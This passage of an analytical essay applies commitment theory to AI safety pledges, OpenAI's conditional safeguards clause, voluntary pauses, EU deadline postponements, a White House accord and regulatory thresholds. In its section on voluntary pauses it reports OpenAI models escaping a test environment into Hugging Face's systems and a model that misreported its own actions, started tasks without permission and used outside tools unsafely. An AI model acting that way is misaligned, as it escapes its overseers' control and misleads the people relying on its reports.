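3. One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

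Time inconsistency and Anthropic's own account would both explain why it dropped the pledge, and they differ only about what it would have done if rivals had accepted binding limits, which they did not. Suppose that Anthropic's safeguards fall short. If rivals haven't accepted similar limits, pausing is worth 0 to Anthropic and continuing is worth 2, so it continues on either account. If they have, pausing is worth 4. On Anthropic's account, continuing would then be worth less, say 3, and it would have kept its word. On the time inconsistency account, continuing would be worth more, say 5, because racing is worth most against rivals who hold back. Commercial pressure could also explain the decision, since a pause would have cost the company far more in 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, than in 2023.

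By Conitzer's definition, the pledge was never a commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise it, and that the pledge included a warning that the company might do so if other developers made no similar promises. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic created to guard its public mission, and no outsider can block them.

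In theory, a leader gains nothing from an announcement it is free to drop, but Anthropic credits the policy with real effects. It says the policy pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is judging its own work, and its rivals may have had other reasons. Still, a company faces consequences for breaking a public promise. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

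California's law gives developers a reason to promise little in the safety frameworks they publish. Calvin also complains that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic promised less in the document that a state could enforce. Anthropic's explanation is that it wants the voluntary policy to stay focused on the most severe risks.

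### A clause that depends on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

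OpenAI broke no promise by adding this clause, because it announced in advance how its requirements would respond to new circumstances, as a planner who can commit would. The clause could also make rivals more careful. In the earlier example of two racing AI teams, a team that skips safety precautions to move faster gains if its rival always stays safe, but ends up worse off than before if the rival immediately skips them too. An unconditional promise to be safe therefore rewards a rival for skipping precautions, and a credible threat to do the same removes that reward.

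The clause is a weak version of that threat. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival, so it would match only part of the rival's gain in speed. The threat also has no effect on a developer that already has poor safeguards and doesn't intend to improve them. In that case the clause can only lower OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI's leadership, which would benefit from an adjustment, decides whether to approve recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees it.

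### Pauses by choice

Companies have also held back models to their own disadvantage. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and said it was ready to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control.

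In September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks with less help. But it misreported its own actions more often than the previous version, started tasks without asking permission and turned to outside tools where that could be unsafe.

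Theory can explain both decisions without any commitment. A model that lies about its work harms paying customers, so OpenAI had a reason to withhold it when the time came, just as a regulator who has promised nothing will still block a model that does more harm than good. OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it would have by abandoning it, because it plans to build on the model with further training. It may also have wanted to reassure regulators, since the US consumer protection and competition agency, the Federal Trade Commission, was investigating several AI companies at the time. The decisions are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's interests sometimes favour caution, but weak evidence that it would keep a promise against its interests.

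Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and alignment work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when only a few months separate the leading US companies. Anthropic therefore slowed down even though it had dropped its pledge to pause. But it chose the length of the delay itself and announced it while preparing a share sale and campaigning for legislation, so the announcement may have been partly for show. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from the same month that Anthropic had activated part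 of its scaling policy.

Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals. It met one of them, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its January 2027 target, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company had only moderate confidence in this goal when it set it, so the target wasn't trivial. But a company that picks its own goals and judges the results can usually arrange to succeed, and its success is little evidence of whether it will keep promises that require more sacrifice.

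### Postponed duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, originally scheduled most duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for August 2026. Duties on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. An amending law known as the omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready.

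A legal deadline is a weaker commitment when companies expect it to be postponed. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company an extra 2, and being unprepared when the duties apply costs it 5. A company that sees a 70% chance of postponement expects to lose only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 by waiting, so it waits. If most companies do the same, enforcing the deadline would push useful products off the market, so postponing becomes the legislature's best choice. Houses built on a flood plain put the government in a similar position, because protecting them becomes its best choice.

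Late standards, industry lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States and China would each explain the postponement too. These explanations overlap, because company experts help write the technical standards and have less reason to hurry if they expect the deadline to slip. One postponement cannot show which cause was decisive, but a comparison of many deadlines could. If missing standards are the cause, legislators should postpone only the duties that depend on them. If lobbying is the cause, the best-organised industries should win the longest delays. If time inconsistency is the cause, legislators should postpone the duties for which companies needed to invest early and did not.

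### A voluntary accord in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, assigns an internal team to check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor, and has an independent board committee oversee the rest.

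The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The possibility of a law can still act as a threat, but the administration's repeated rejection of sweeping federal legislation makes that threat hard to believe. The FTC's investigation relies on existing laws, so it is probably more persuasive. Federal policy has also changed quickly. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary scheme in June for government scrutiny of advanced models before release, then apparently went in the other direction with the accord.

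At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies added dates to the commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees only "aim" to meet by the January date. The dates are not binding, but outsiders can use them to see when a commitment has been broken, which they cannot do with a general promise to be careful.

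Two developers that share revenue can both gain from safety floors that they cannot promise each other to keep. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help them commit to such floors, but Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development. A legal requirement would avoid the antitrust problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but asks for legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He is asking the government to impose a commitment that competing companies have trouble making on their own.

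### Numerical thresholds in AI laws

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 assign the heaviest duties based on a company's annual revenue, and New York's threshold is 500 million dollars. Officials can check compute and revenue against records, but capability is harder to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out this level of capability was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

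A revenue threshold is hard to exploit. Suppose that duties starting at 500 million dollars in revenue cost a company 5 million dollars a year, and that each extra dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit. The company would hold its revenue down to the threshold only if that revenue would otherwise have been less than 525 million dollars. A compute threshold is easier to avoid. If every tenfold increase in computation improves a model by the same amount, a developer that stops at a threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of using 1.1 × 10²⁵ gives up only about 4% of the improvement from a tenfold increase.

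The leading developers passed these computation thresholds long ago, so the thresholds give them no reason to hold back. Smaller developers close to a threshold are more likely to avoid crossing it. Outsiders could look for this only if those developers published how much computation they use, and even then there may be too few models for the bunching analysis that worked on Japanese cars.

The thresholds may also change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's figure as technology changes, and Congress could override state laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have displaced significant parts of state AI law, according to Calvin. A developer deciding whether to stay below a state's threshold therefore has to guess how long that threshold will last.
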